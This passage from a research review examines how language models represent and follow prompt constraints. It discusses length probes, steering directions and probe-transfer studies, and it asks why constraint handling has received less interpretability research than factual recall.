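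Two of their datasets come closer to a stated length limit, because the prompt fixes the length. In one, the model counts up from 0 to a given number, and in the other it counts down from a given number to 0. A probe can do well on the countdown by reading the number the model has just written, which gives the amount left. Counting up requires subtracting the current number from the target. In Llama, the probe's error was 4.4 tokens for counting down and 34.4 for counting up. Subtraction can't be the only difficulty, because a similar gap exists before the model has written anything.

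Probes trained on these counting tasks did not beat a constant guess on ordinary answers in any of 22 tests, while probes trained on ordinary answers beat it on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 tests. Models may therefore represent a length fixed by the prompt differently from one the prompt leaves open. But each counting probe was trained on only 301 examples, all lists of numbers, and could easily have learned something specific to such lists.

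*LARFT* (2026), which presents a method for training models to obey length instructions, reports probes that predict the length of the finished response when the prompt states a length. At the last generated token, the probes work even in the early layers, because the final length is the amount already written and they need only the token's position. At the first token, the information has to come from the prompt, and the probes fail in the early layers and improve sharply around layer 10.

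The first-token result is still ambiguous, because if a prompt asks for 200 words and the model roughly complies, a probe can predict the final length from the "200" in the instruction. Training and testing a probe only on answers with the same requested length would show whether the activations also predict how far each answer will miss that length. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) trains probes to predict how many tokens a model has written so far in a summary, both with and without a length constraint in the prompt. This control can help separate the effect of an instruction from counting that the model does without one.

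*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) gives the clearest account of a counting circuit. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text wrapped at a fixed width, which the model has to infer from earlier lines. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in its activations, and attention heads compare this with the line width to estimate the space left. The model then predicts a line break if the next word won't fit. The researchers could change its predictions by altering the represented count. It isn't known whether models use a similar mechanism for instructions like "under 20 words", where the limit is stated and the unit is words rather than characters.

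Behavioural tests suggest that strong models have little trouble reading a stated limit. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory requirements to 100 detailed instructions, such as exactly five sentences and at least ten, and asked models whether the instruction contained a conflict. On length conflicts, GPT-4o had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88.1%, close to its 88.3% average for conflicts within one type of constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.0% on length and between 86.5% and 88.5% on the other types.

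A model can spot that five and ten are incompatible by comparing two numbers in the prompt, but to keep to five sentences it must also track its answer as it writes. The limit of one sentence in *RealControlBench* hardly requires counting, and with the instruction in the prompt the three models kept to it about as often as to the other constraints. A limit of 200 words would be a harder test. The 21 constraints in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) include limits at several scales, such as 25 words to a sentence and two to four sentences to a paragraph. Compliance in the five models tested varied with the type, number and order of the constraints in the prompt. A probe study using the same prompts could show whether the running count is less accurate in answers that break a limit.

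### Circuit, direction or neither

In the table, "circuit" means researchers have identified components that carry the requirement to the output and tested them by intervention. "Direction" means adding or subtracting a vector makes the model comply more often.

| Constraint | Circuit | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a word | Partial: 35 components in Llama-2-7b-chat | Only by subtracting the vector for including it |
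| Include a word | None found | Yes, one for each word |
| All lowercase | None found | Yes, strong in three models |
| No commas | None found | Yes, but unreliable |
| Reply in a given language, or highlight text | None found | Yes |
| End with a question | None found | Very weak at best |
| End with a fixed sentence | None found | None that works |
| One sentence | None found | Yes, but strong only in Qwen3-8B |
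| Be brief | None found | Yes, with adjustable strength |
| Stay under a stated number of words | None found | None for a specific limit, though probes can predict the final length |
| Keep to a line width inferred from the text | Yes, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, as part of the circuit |

Finding a direction doesn't show which components write the instruction into the residual stream, which ones act on it, or whether different instructions share any of them. The lowercase instruction looks like the easiest one to study for this. Its direction is strong, a single SAE feature nearly matches it in Gemma-2-9B, and a violation often appears at the first token, so researchers could measure the logit difference between "The" and "the" while patching one attention head at a time. The same experiment wouldn't work for an instruction about the closing sentence, because the relevant token may come hundreds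 of positions later.

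## Whether constraints share a common mechanism

Each direction in the previous section came from a single instruction, so those results don't show whether a model uses the same mechanism to obey "answer in lowercase" and "do not use the word Paris". The model may have a general signal for complying with any instruction. Alternatively, each constraint may draw on a separate skill, such as counting words or recognising formal language, with no general representation of compliance.

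The two views make different predictions about a probe that learns to detect compliance with one type of constraint and then faces another. Suppose that an answer to a prompt with constraint type $k$ produces the activation

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu}_k + \tau\,(\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}_k)$$

where $\tau$ is $+1$ if the answer complies and $-1$ if it doesn't, $\mathbf{s}$ is a compliance signal common to all types, and $\mathbf{c}_k$ is whatever marks compliance with type $k$ alone. This has the same form as Bürger and colleagues' model of truth and negation. A probe trained on type $j$ learns roughly $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}_j$. If $\mathbf{s}$ is perpendicular to the specific signals, the probe separates good answers from bad ones on type $k$ in proportion to

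$$(\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}_j)\cdot(\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}_k) = \lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2 + \mathbf{c}_j\cdot\mathbf{c}_k$$

If constraints share a large general signal, a probe trained on one type should work on every type. Otherwise, it should work only on types that produce similar activations and score at chance on the rest. It could even score below chance. For example, a probe trained on "include the word house" might only detect the word "house", and it would then get "leave out the word house" backwards.

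### A compliance signal that doesn't transfer

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, ran this test with linear probes that predict whether a model follows an instruction. They distinguished the task, such as writing a résumé, from the type of instruction attached to it, such as avoiding commas. The probes had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks missing from their training data, but 0.50 to 0.56 on instruction types missing from it.

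The first result shows that the activations contain usable information about compliance, beyond what can be inferred from the topic of the request. The second is close to what the separate-skills view predicts. The transfer results support a dimension that spans tasks but not constraints, although other researchers have cited this study as evidence of a single "instruction-following dimension".

Stronger type-specific signals might be hiding a general signal. If so, training a linear probe on many instruction types together should help, because unrelated type-specific signals partly cancel. The average of 23 unrelated signals of equal length has a twenty-third of the squared length of each one, while a signal shared by all 23 types would keep its full length. Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 instruction types, and transfer was again near chance. This makes a strong general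 signal unlikely, at least one that a linear probe can find.

Steering along the probe's direction improved compliance only slightly. The researchers also found that the direction depends on how the prompt is phrased, so the probe may partly detect wordings that the model handles well.

### Nine tasks in three models

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) make the most explicit case for separate skills. Using the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, they trained a specialist probe for each of nine tasks to distinguish answers that satisfy the prompt from answers that don't. They also trained a general probe on all nine tasks at once. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over all layers, probe types and token positions.

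| Task | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Leave out a word | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Valid JSON | 82% | 81% | 83% |
| Formal or informal register | 75% | 78% | 67% |
| Number of words | 73% | 76% | 72% |
| Include a word | 73% | 75% | 68% |
| Toxic or non-toxic comment | 70% | 74% | 62% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 69% | 71% | 63% |
| News topic | 66% | 69% | 60% |
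| General probe | 68% | 72% | 63% |

The general probe scores 4 to 8 points below the average specialist, but above the topic specialist in all three models. This comparison is limited evidence for or against a shared mechanism. A general probe could do well by learning nine unrelated cues, and it could do worse than the specialists even if a shared signal existed, because each specialist can also use cues specific to its own task.

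The transfer results are more relevant. Probes trained on a single task mostly did poorly on other tasks, but there were exceptions, such as Llama's topic probe, which reached 78% to 87% on sentiment and on leaving out a word. Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute the pattern to skills that related tasks share. This is plausible for topic and sentiment, but it is harder to see what skill recognising sports news shares with avoiding the word "dog".

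They then tested whether different probes rely on the same information, using a method called iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the source task and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until accuracy falls below 55%.
4. Remove all the recorded directions from the activations of a different, target task, and measure how much the target task's probe suffers.

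They express the damage as a share of the accuracy above chance. If the target task's probe has accuracy $A$ before the removal and $A'$ after it, the drop is

$$\frac{A - A'}{A - 0.5}$$

Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence on each other, and where dependence existed, it was often one-way. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information from the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks. Removing what the general probe had learned did little harm to most task-specific probes, which is direct evidence against a signal that they all use.

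Rocchetti and Ferrara call this a causal test, but it only changes the probes' input. The model never writes an answer with the information removed, so the experiment can't show that the model would still comply without it. The best probes for two tasks may also come from different layers, and the researchers acknowledge that directions from one layer may not line up with the same information in another. Removing the wrong directions would make related tasks look independent.

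### What the probes may be detecting

The gap in probe accuracy between instructions to include a word and instructions to leave it out is a reason for caution about all these accuracies. For a given word and sentence, one instruction is satisfied exactly when the other is violated. A probe that detects whether the word appears should therefore be equally accurate on both, but accuracy is 7 to 15 points higher for leaving a word out. The researchers also found that exclusion becomes detectable in the first few layers and inclusion only in later ones.

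The way they built the data may explain this. Most of their failed answers are correct answers to a different version of the prompt, such as a 20-word sentence paired with a request for five words. This swap produces failures for inclusion, since a sentence written to include "cat" usually lacks "recipe", but rarely for exclusion, since a sentence written to avoid "cat" nearly always avoids "recipe" too. Sentences that break an exclusion rule therefore have to come from a different source, and a probe might succeed by detecting their source or style.

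Probes can also pick up the format of a prompt. To check for this, Rocchetti and Ferrara measured how strongly ordinary open-ended text, such as a continuation of "What a beautiful", activates the directions the probes had found. In Qwen, open-ended text often activated these directions more strongly than text written under a constraint, so the directions probably capture general features of language. In Llama, open-ended text activated them only weakly for most tasks. But only the constrained prompts used the chat format, so a direction that responds to that format would produce the same result. An unconstrained request in the chat format would have been a better control. Cai and colleagues' closing-sentence probes are another reason for caution, since they were accurate but useless for steering.

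### Planning before the answer or monitoring during it

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tracked accuracy over time. It stayed near 50% on the template tokens between the prompt and the answer, rose sharply once the answer began, then held at 85% to 95%, peaking at the token that ends the answer. They conclude that models monitor constraints while writing rather than planning for them in advance.

Probes may perform at chance before the answer because of how the experiment was designed. The models didn't write their own answers during the test. Instead, the researchers ran each model over prompts joined to answers collected beforehand from four language models and existing text. A transformer's activations don't depend on later tokens, so they are the same before a good answer as before a bad one. If each prompt appears equally often with good and bad answers, no probe can beat 50% at that point,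 however much the model has planned.

High probe accuracy during the answer also does not establish that the model is monitoring whether it follows the constraint. A probe can detect that a review is negative because the review is full of complaints, and the model may represent those complaints without checking them against the request. Testing for planning requires answers that the model writes itself. Merzouk and colleagues did this and found that activations before the first word partly predict the answer's length, although some of that information comes from the question.

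### Where the instruction sits

Two studies of tasks in which the instruction determines the correct answer suggest how the two views might be combined. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model summarises an instruction before it reads the question. They tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on pairs of instructions that apply to the same input, such as giving an adjective's comparative or its antonym.

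The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. They then gave the model only the question, preceded by a meaningless filler token, and replaced the filler's activation with the recorded one. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking, so the activation at that one position holds a usable summary of the instruction, which they call an instruction vector. A linear probe also identified which of the eight tasks a vector came from with over 98% accuracy, even when the instructions were reworded.

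Although the tasks are linearly separable, the vectors' effects don't simply add up. Patching two layers together helped more than the sum of patching each alone:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) > f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

For the question of whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together worked much better than patching them separately. The main measure, reciprocal rank, exaggerates this effect. It is 1 for the top answer, 0.5 for the second and 0.01 for the hundredth. Two patches that each lift an answer from 100th to 10th place gain 0.09 each, but together they could lift it to first place and gain 0.99, even if their effects on the logit are additive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the logits, which makes a real interaction more likely. Such an interaction would mean that patching one component at a time can miss components that matter only in combination.

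In the 1-billion-parameter models, they traced which attention heads carry information from the instruction to the answer. The active heads were nearly the same across most tasks in the earliest layers and differed in later ones. They propose that a common process builds the instruction vector, which then selects a circuit suited to the task. The base models already form such vectors, and instruction training teaches the model to use them to select circuits. If constraints work the same way, a probe for compliance could fail to transfer even though every instruction passes through the same early heads. Nobody has shown that constraints do work this way, and they may not, because "under 20 words" doesn't select an answer the way "give the antonym" does.

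A model may use different mechanisms even for the same task when the prompt presents it differently. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared written instructions ("Map a country to its capital city") with worked examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago"). For each format, they looked for the attention heads that most helped the model do about 50 simple tasks, and summed the average outputs of the top 20 to get a function vector. Adding the instruction vector to prompts that contained no instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

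Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples mostly engage different heads. The two formats shared 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The sets are still clearly related, because two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.4 heads on average, roughly a tenth of the observed overlap. Using both formats' function vectors together worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they carry different information, though for some models doubling one vector worked about as well. The researchers note that their method didn't find a common representation, but that they can't prove none exists.

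*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (ICML 2026) places more emphasis on what different prompting styles have in common. It attributes performance differences between prompts to how strongly each prompt activates certain heads, so two prompts could use the same representation and still produce different answers.

### Predicting compliance from the activations

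*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that a probe that predicts compliance also needs a suitable baseline. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The prompt never mentioned the ban, so the model had to learn it from training. Probes at the last token of the prompt then predicted, for each of 100 new dishes, which of the five ingredients the recipe would leave out.

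| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common outcome overall | 65.0% | 325 |
| Guess the most common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4% | 387 |
| Best linear probe | 81.6% | 408 |
| Best nonlinear probe | 83.8% | 419 |
| The model's own statement of what it would use | 87.8% | 439 |

Comparison with the first row makes the linear probe look better than it is. The recipes left out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19% of the time, so anyone who always guesses "no cream" and "garlic" will usually be right without looking at the model. The second row shows the result of always guessing the more common answer for each of the five ingredients. The linear probe gets just 21 more predictions right than this baseline, using the best of four layers, which Agarwal appears to have picked on the same 100 dishes. Almost all of the nonlinear probe's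 advantage comes from soy sauce and sugar, the ingredients whose use varied most between dishes.

Even this advantage may be unrelated to a constraint. A probe that detects whether a dish is Japanese can predict soy sauce, and Agarwal acknowledges that the gain may reflect which ingredients suit the dish. Garlic is also absent from only 19% of the recipes used to label the probe data. The trained models avoided all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes, so these recipes can't come from a model that obeyed the ban at that rate. The probe may just be predicting which ingredients a model without that training would use.

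The model's own statement of which ingredients it would use beats the probes, but asking for that statement is nearly the same as asking for the recipe. Answering doesn't require the model to recognise that it is following a rule. When Agarwal asked which traditional ingredients the model would avoid, the original model named an average of 0.48 of the five. This fell to 0.16 after training on corrected recipes and to 0.07 after training with a reward for leaving the ingredients out.

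The reward also made the model worse at describing what other people cook. Its answers about what a professional chef would use included at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time before training and 14% afterwards. Agarwal concludes that the model learned to suppress the words in any context rather than to follow a rule about its own recipes. A ban learned this way may not involve a general compliance signal, because the model can satisfy it without representing that it was given an instruction.

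### Several constraints at once

Most of this evidence comes from prompts with one constraint. Real requests often combine several, such as a formal email of under 50 words that doesn't use the word "meeting". For these requests, an account of a shared mechanism would have to explain which constraint the model drops when it doesn't meet them all.

Compliance rates for individual constraints can't distinguish the possible mechanisms. Suppose that a model keeps each of ten constraints 90% of the time. The failures could still be distributed in very different ways:

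| How failures occur | Average number broken | Answers that keep all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All ten fail together | 1 | 90% |
| Each fails independently | 1 | 35% |
| Exactly one fails every time | 1 | 0% |

If compliance depends on a single signal that is sometimes weak, failures should cluster in the same answers, as in the first row. Separate skills would give something like the second row, and competition between constraints would push the results towards the third. The comparison needs repeated answers to the same prompt, because differences in difficulty between prompts would be enough to make failures cluster.

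Purpura and colleagues studied 21 constraints and found that compliance depends on their type, number and order. The effect of type is expected if constraints rely on separate skills, since counting words is harder than writing in lowercase. The effect of order is harder to explain with simple versions of either view, because moving a constraint within the prompt changes neither the skill it requires nor the general demand to comply. But moving it could change how much attention it receives or which instructions the model has processed before reading it.

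Competition could also explain why adding a constraint lowers compliance with the others. The ICML paper on shared task representations attributes at least some failures to competing representations that weaken the signal for the intended task. If constraints weaken one another in the same way, the one with the weakest signal should fail first. But when instructions contradict each other, models sometimes revert to default tendencies, such as writing longer answers, regardless of which instruction has priority. So the model's behavior without instructions probably matters too, as semantic pressure does for a single forbidden word.

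Rocchetti and Ferrara leave prompts with several constraints to future work. One way to study them would be to train a separate probe for each constraint in the email example, using answers the model generated. Researchers could then compare answers that break the length limit with answers that use the banned word "meeting". If one common signal governs compliance, the signals from all the probes should weaken together before a failure. If the constraints compete, the signal for the broken constraint should weaken while the others hold steady or strengthen.

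## Why constraint handling has been studied less than factual recall

Researchers who study negation and constraints often describe the subject as neglected. According to Rana, the vast majority of work on instruction following concerns what a model should do, not what it should avoid. Zhou and colleagues write that interpretability research has paid less attention to composition, where one word changes the effect of another, than to cases where separate contributions add up. Both claims come from papers intended to fill the gap they describe, and neither is based on a count of studies.

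Published counts of interpretability papers don't show whether constraint handling has been studied less than factual recall. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, but treats the field as one topic and finds it at only three venues. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tracks the field's growth through the Scopus database, though its researchers had trouble finding search terms that excluded mechanistic explanations from other disciplines. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) has the most detailed labels. Its researchers retrieved 14,676 papers on interpretability in language processing, kept 2,009, and had a language model label each one by research field and type of method. Labeling the task each paper studied would have answered the question, but no one seems to have published a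 count by task.

The nearest substitute is *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) that sorts over 200 papers into eight areas of application. One area, "Knowledge Management", has 41 papers. None of the eight is instruction following or negation, though the safety category has entries that are probably the steering study by Stolfo and colleagues and the SAE study by He and colleagues. The survey covers only research with a practical use, and its knowledge category includes more than recall.

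The 2024 review by Rai and colleagues has a heading for "Knowledge Mechanisms" but none for instructions. Its table of seven known circuits includes neither instructions nor factual recall, so the table isn't evidence of a gap. Constraints have probably had less attention than recall, but that is a judgement, and nobody has measured the difference.

### What each literature has

The difference is easier to see in what researchers can build on.

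| | Factual recall | Negation and constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | CounterFact and ZsRE | IFEval for behaviour, RealControlBench for steering |
| Results repeated by other groups | Causal tracing, in several model families | Steering towards lowercase, but no whole circuit |
| Competing accounts | Local storage or distributed circuits | Construction, suppression or weaker retrieval, for "not" only |

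CounterFact, a collection of factual statements from Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper, is now widely used, including by constraint researchers. *Forbidden Facts* took its prompts from CounterFact and used the existing account of recall as the baseline circuit that the prohibition interferes with. Most other constraint researchers wrote their own prompts, so their figures are hard to compare.

Replications have also changed what researchers believe about recall. When Choe and colleagues repeated causal tracing on other model families, for example, the result for MLPs didn't hold in Qwen-based models. The component-level study of prohibitions hasn't been repeated outside the Llama-2 family.

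The constraint literature has grown quickly since 2025. The main studies that trace how a model computes "not" all date from 2026 and already give conflicting explanations for why the computation fails. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) examines the depth at which a model moves from reading an instruction to carrying it out. Its prompts list pairs such as "fruit: mango, metal: iron" and end with a keyword that says which item to return. The researchers replace the instruction partway through the network, which can redirect the answer only if the model has not yet read the instruction. Cai and colleagues have given steering research a common set of five constraints.

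This growth doesn't show that the gap is closing, because research on recall has continued and the whole field has expanded. Researchers still test new methods on much the same tasks. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses eleven standard tasks, each in GPT-2 and Pythia versions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses three small tasks in GPT-2 Small, including acronym completion, and a fourth in a four-layer model. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) collects interpretability studies and questions for evaluating research. One question concerns a constraint, namely why a model struggles to write a specified number of words. But most of the replication tasks are small completions of the same kind, and factual recall is one item among many. Recall has been studied more than constraints, but it isn't the field's usual test case.

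### Factual questions as constraints

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a constraint. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) treats a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. For example, a request for a film that was made by a certain director and won a certain award has two constraints. Each constraint is a pair $(C_k, V_k)$, where $C_k$ is the part of the prompt that names the constraint and $V_k$ is a test that returns 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise. An answer is a factual error if any test returns 0.

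They tested all three sizes of Llama-2 on over 40,000 prompts in ten datasets, three of them from CounterFact. When the model's final position attended strongly to the words that named the constraint, the answer was more often correct. Their predictor, SAT Probe, uses nothing but these attention weights:

$$\hat{P}(V_k = 1) = \sigma(w^\top A_k + b)$$

Here $A_k$ lists the attention from each head in each layer to constraint $k$, and logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$. For a question with several constraints, the method multiplies their probabilities. If it estimates a 0.9 chance that the answer is right about the director and a 0.6 chance that it is right about the award, its estimate for the whole answer is 0.54.

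SAT Probe predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence, and combining the two usually worked best. SAT Probe can also indicate which constraint the answer breaks, whereas confidence is a single number for the whole answer. A single predictor trained on a mixture of constraint types did about as well as separate predictors. That mixture included the types used for testing, so the result may not reflect the general signal that Heo and colleagues failed to find for instructions. They tested on types missing from the training data.

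The results are correlational, because the researchers didn't change the model's attention to see whether its answers changed. Familiarity also explains part of them. Llama-2 was more accurate about popular basketball players, and its attention to a player's name correlated with the player's popularity (a rank correlation of at least 0.65). A model may attend more to a popular name because it has more stored information to retrieve there. But attention predicted errors better than popularity did, so familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

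Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that instructions are constraints too, but leave them to future work. Extending their work to instructions isn't straightforward, because the constraints in a factual question determine which answer is true. A model that names the wrong film has usually failed to retrieve something. An instruction such as "do not say Paris" doesn't change the true answer, so a model that breaks it may have retrieved the fact correctly. Attention probably also means something different in the two cases. In Rana's study, Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in about nine out of ten bans, both when it obeyed and when it didn't.

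One of the ten datasets comes close to testing instruction constraints. The model must give a word that starts with one given letter and ends with another, which is a requirement about form rather than fact. But meeting that requirement is the whole task, whereas a model asked for the capital of France in lowercase can name the right city and still break the rule by writing "Paris".

### One answer in one place

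The most obvious explanation is that recall produces a short answer at a known position, whereas many constraints apply to a whole text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), one of the first circuit studies of a language model, studied indirect object identification, which it calls a "crisp task". The model has to choose between two names, as in the sentences that Dahiya and Blondin later used. By the paper's three standards, the resulting circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model, contain every component the model uses for the task, and contain no others. Checking any of these standards means repeatedly disabling components and rescoring the answer, which takes little compute if the answer is one token.

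*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task for four reasons. The correct answer is a single token, which makes it easy to score, and the template varies in controlled ways. GPT-2 Small gets some prompts right and others wrong, and earlier circuit studies provide a comparison. A constraint such as a 200-word limit has no single correct token to score.

Besides being hard to score, constraints that apply to a whole answer are hard to study with activation patching. If a researcher patches one component while a model writes under a word limit, the patched run may pick a different word from the original run. The two runs then continue different texts, so the activation at the fiftieth token of one no longer corresponds to the activation at the fiftieth token of the other. This follows from how models generate text, though no source cited here gives it as a reason for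 avoiding constraints. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests Qwen3 on IFEval, whose instructions apply to whole answers, but works around the problem by patching activations only while the model reads the prompt. The researchers describe this part of their study as diagnostic and not "a full mechanistic account".

The strongest objection is that *Forbidden Facts* and Rana's study both use one-word constraint tasks, so the problem has had a solution since 2023. These tasks are unrealistic, since hardly anyone wants a one-word answer that leaves out the only correct word. But even the instruction to write in lowercase, which a model often follows or breaks at the first token of an ordinary answer, has no known circuit.

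Negation is an even clearer counterexample. The prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has a one-word answer in a known position and is as natural as the prompts in recall studies. The length of the answer therefore doesn't explain why research on "not" was delayed until 2026.

### Swapping one word for another

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and these are easy to write for factual recall. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in "The capital of France is" changes the answer and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the two names take up the same number of tokens, every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Adding a constraint such as "do not say Paris" also lengthens the prompt and moves later words to new positions, so a difference between the runs may not be caused by the constraint.

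Studies still commonly compare a prompt that includes an instruction with the same prompt without it, as in the steering study by Cai and colleagues. This comparison controls for the question but not for the presence of an extra sentence.

*Forbidden Facts* largely removed this obstacle by pairing a ban on "Florida" with a ban on "California". The keyword prompts in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* allow a similar swap, with "metal" in place of "fruit". Researchers could also swap "under 20 words" and "under 50 words", but the answers would soon diverge, which brings back the previous problem. For negation, Zhou and colleagues swap "indeed" and "not".

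Clean swaps are harder to design for constraints than for factual recall, but they are possible for most constraints. No paper cited here gives this difficulty as a reason for studying recall instead, so the claim that it discouraged researchers is an inference from the methods.

### Adding and composing

Zhou and colleagues give a more theoretical reason. They write that many earlier studies chose settings where the prediction is a sum of separate pieces of evidence. Negation isn't such a setting. Chughtai and colleagues expected the additive pattern to carry over to other tasks, which would have made recall a natural starting point for studying them.

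*Forbidden Facts* used first-order patching, which counts only direct effects, partly so that the separate effects would add up. But it also found that the suppressor heads attended more to the forbidden word when that word was also the answer the model expected. The word's presence in the instruction therefore can't fully determine how strongly these heads respond to it.

One objection to this explanation is that the field's standard tools don't require additivity. Path patching, for example, traces how one component acts through another. Researchers used it in 2022 to find the 26 attention heads of the indirect-object circuit, some of which suppress the wrong name. Zhou and colleagues used a form of it to study negation.

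Researchers can't have chosen recall because they knew it was additive. Causal tracing made recall a popular subject in 2022, and Chughtai and colleagues didn't publish the additive account until 2024. Researchers may have chosen tasks that their methods explained well and dropped others, which would have the same effect, but we can't check this because abandoned projects rarely lead to papers.

### Small base models

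Researchers can study constraint handling only in models that follow instructions, and most early circuits were found in models that don't. GPT-2 Small, for example, does not follow instructions such as "answer in under 20 words", so researchers can't use it to study how models comply with them. Of the seven circuits in the review by Rai and colleagues, six are in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M or toy models with up to four layers, and the seventh, for arithmetic, is in Llama-3-8B. Rai and colleagues also observe that most studies still use smaller models.

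The timing supports this explanation better than the others. Meta released the Llama-2 chat models in 2023, and *Forbidden Facts* appeared in December of that year. Model size may also have delayed work on negation. Tariq and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small scored near chance on their logical tasks, and researchers usually start looking for circuits in tasks the model can do.

A lack of suitable models can explain why research on constraint handling started late, but not why no one has repeated the prohibition study on a newer model. Suitable models have been freely available for about three years, and base models were of some use before that. Stolfo and colleagues improved the compliance of base models with steering vectors, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that base models already form usable summaries of instructions.

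Precedent may explain some of the delay since then, though not recall's initial lead. Researchers need circuits that others have already described to check a new circuit-finding method against. Most published circuits are in GPT-2 Small, so the next paper uses GPT-2 Small as well. The choice of models in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* fits this pattern, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* lists the existing literature among the reasons for its choice. CounterFact gives research on recall a similar advantage.

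### A use for the results

Recall research had an early application in knowledge editing. Models can store wrong or outdated facts, and retraining a large model to correct one fact is expensive. Meng and colleagues used patching to locate the components that store a fact, then changed only those components' weights, for example to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. This gave other researchers an editing method they could compare with alternatives and improve.

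Editing also has agreed measures. Zhang and colleagues propose an evaluation framework that covers how often the edit succeeds, whether unrelated facts stay intact, and whether the model's text remains fluent, with CounterFact and ZsRE as the datasets. Of the 41 papers in their knowledge category, 14 use weight updates as the main intervention. Some of these may not be about correcting facts, and a survey of practical uses will favour topics that have one. Still, an application with standard data and scores probably attracted researchers to factual recall.

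The second half of this explanation is that constraints need no such help from interpretability, because developers can train models to follow them and check the output without examining the model's internals. A program can check a word limit, for instance, by counting the words in the output. *ImpRIF* (2026) says that existing work improves adherence to constraints mainly through training data and the design of instructions. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), for example, trains a 35-billion-parameter agent with 13,000 samples that combine several constraints, and uses automatic checks on whether the output satisfies them.

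But developers can also measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and train it to refuse more often, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues still lists 35 papers under safety and reliability. Easy checking may even help interpretability research, because it provides labels for probes with little effort. Studying how models represent constraints also has a practical use in steering. No source says that researchers ignored the internals of constraint following because external methods were good enough.

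Rai and colleagues report that critics accuse the field of "streetlight interpretability", or studying behaviours because they are easy to study. They say most circuit studies examine simple behaviours with no practical use. If so, usefulness can't be the main reason researchers choose a task, although it may explain why so many chose factual recall.

### How well the explanations are supported

The table ranks the explanations from best to least supported. Knowledge editing and outside checking have separate rows because the evidence for them differs so much.

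| Explanation | Stated as a reason in the papers? | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Recall has one short answer | Yes, for choosing a similar task | Neglect of length and format |
| Early work used small base models | The practice is documented, the effect is inferred | The late start on all constraints, and perhaps on "not" |
| Knowledge editing gave recall a use | The use is documented, the effect is inferred | The amount of work on recall |
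| Additive methods suit recall | Yes, by Zhou and colleagues | Neglect of "not" |
| Recall allows clean swaps | No | Some early difficulty with prohibitions |
| Constraints can be checked from outside | No | Neglect of everything except "not" |

The first explanation ranks highest because researchers cite single-token answers as a reason for choosing a task, and even constraint studies tend to use one-word answers or patch only the prompt. However, it doesn't explain why negation has been studied less. The second fits the timing best but has mostly stopped applying since 2023. Knowledge editing ranks third because there is good evidence that it existed and had standard tests, but its influence on what researchers chose to study is a guess.

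Additivity would rank higher as an explanation for negation alone. It identifies a real difference between "not" and the parts of a factual prompt, but it doesn't fit the dates well, and the existing tools worked on negation once people tried them. Researchers had a workable solution to the problem of clean swaps by the end of 2023. Outside checking ranks last because safety has been studied extensively even though outside checking is possible there too.
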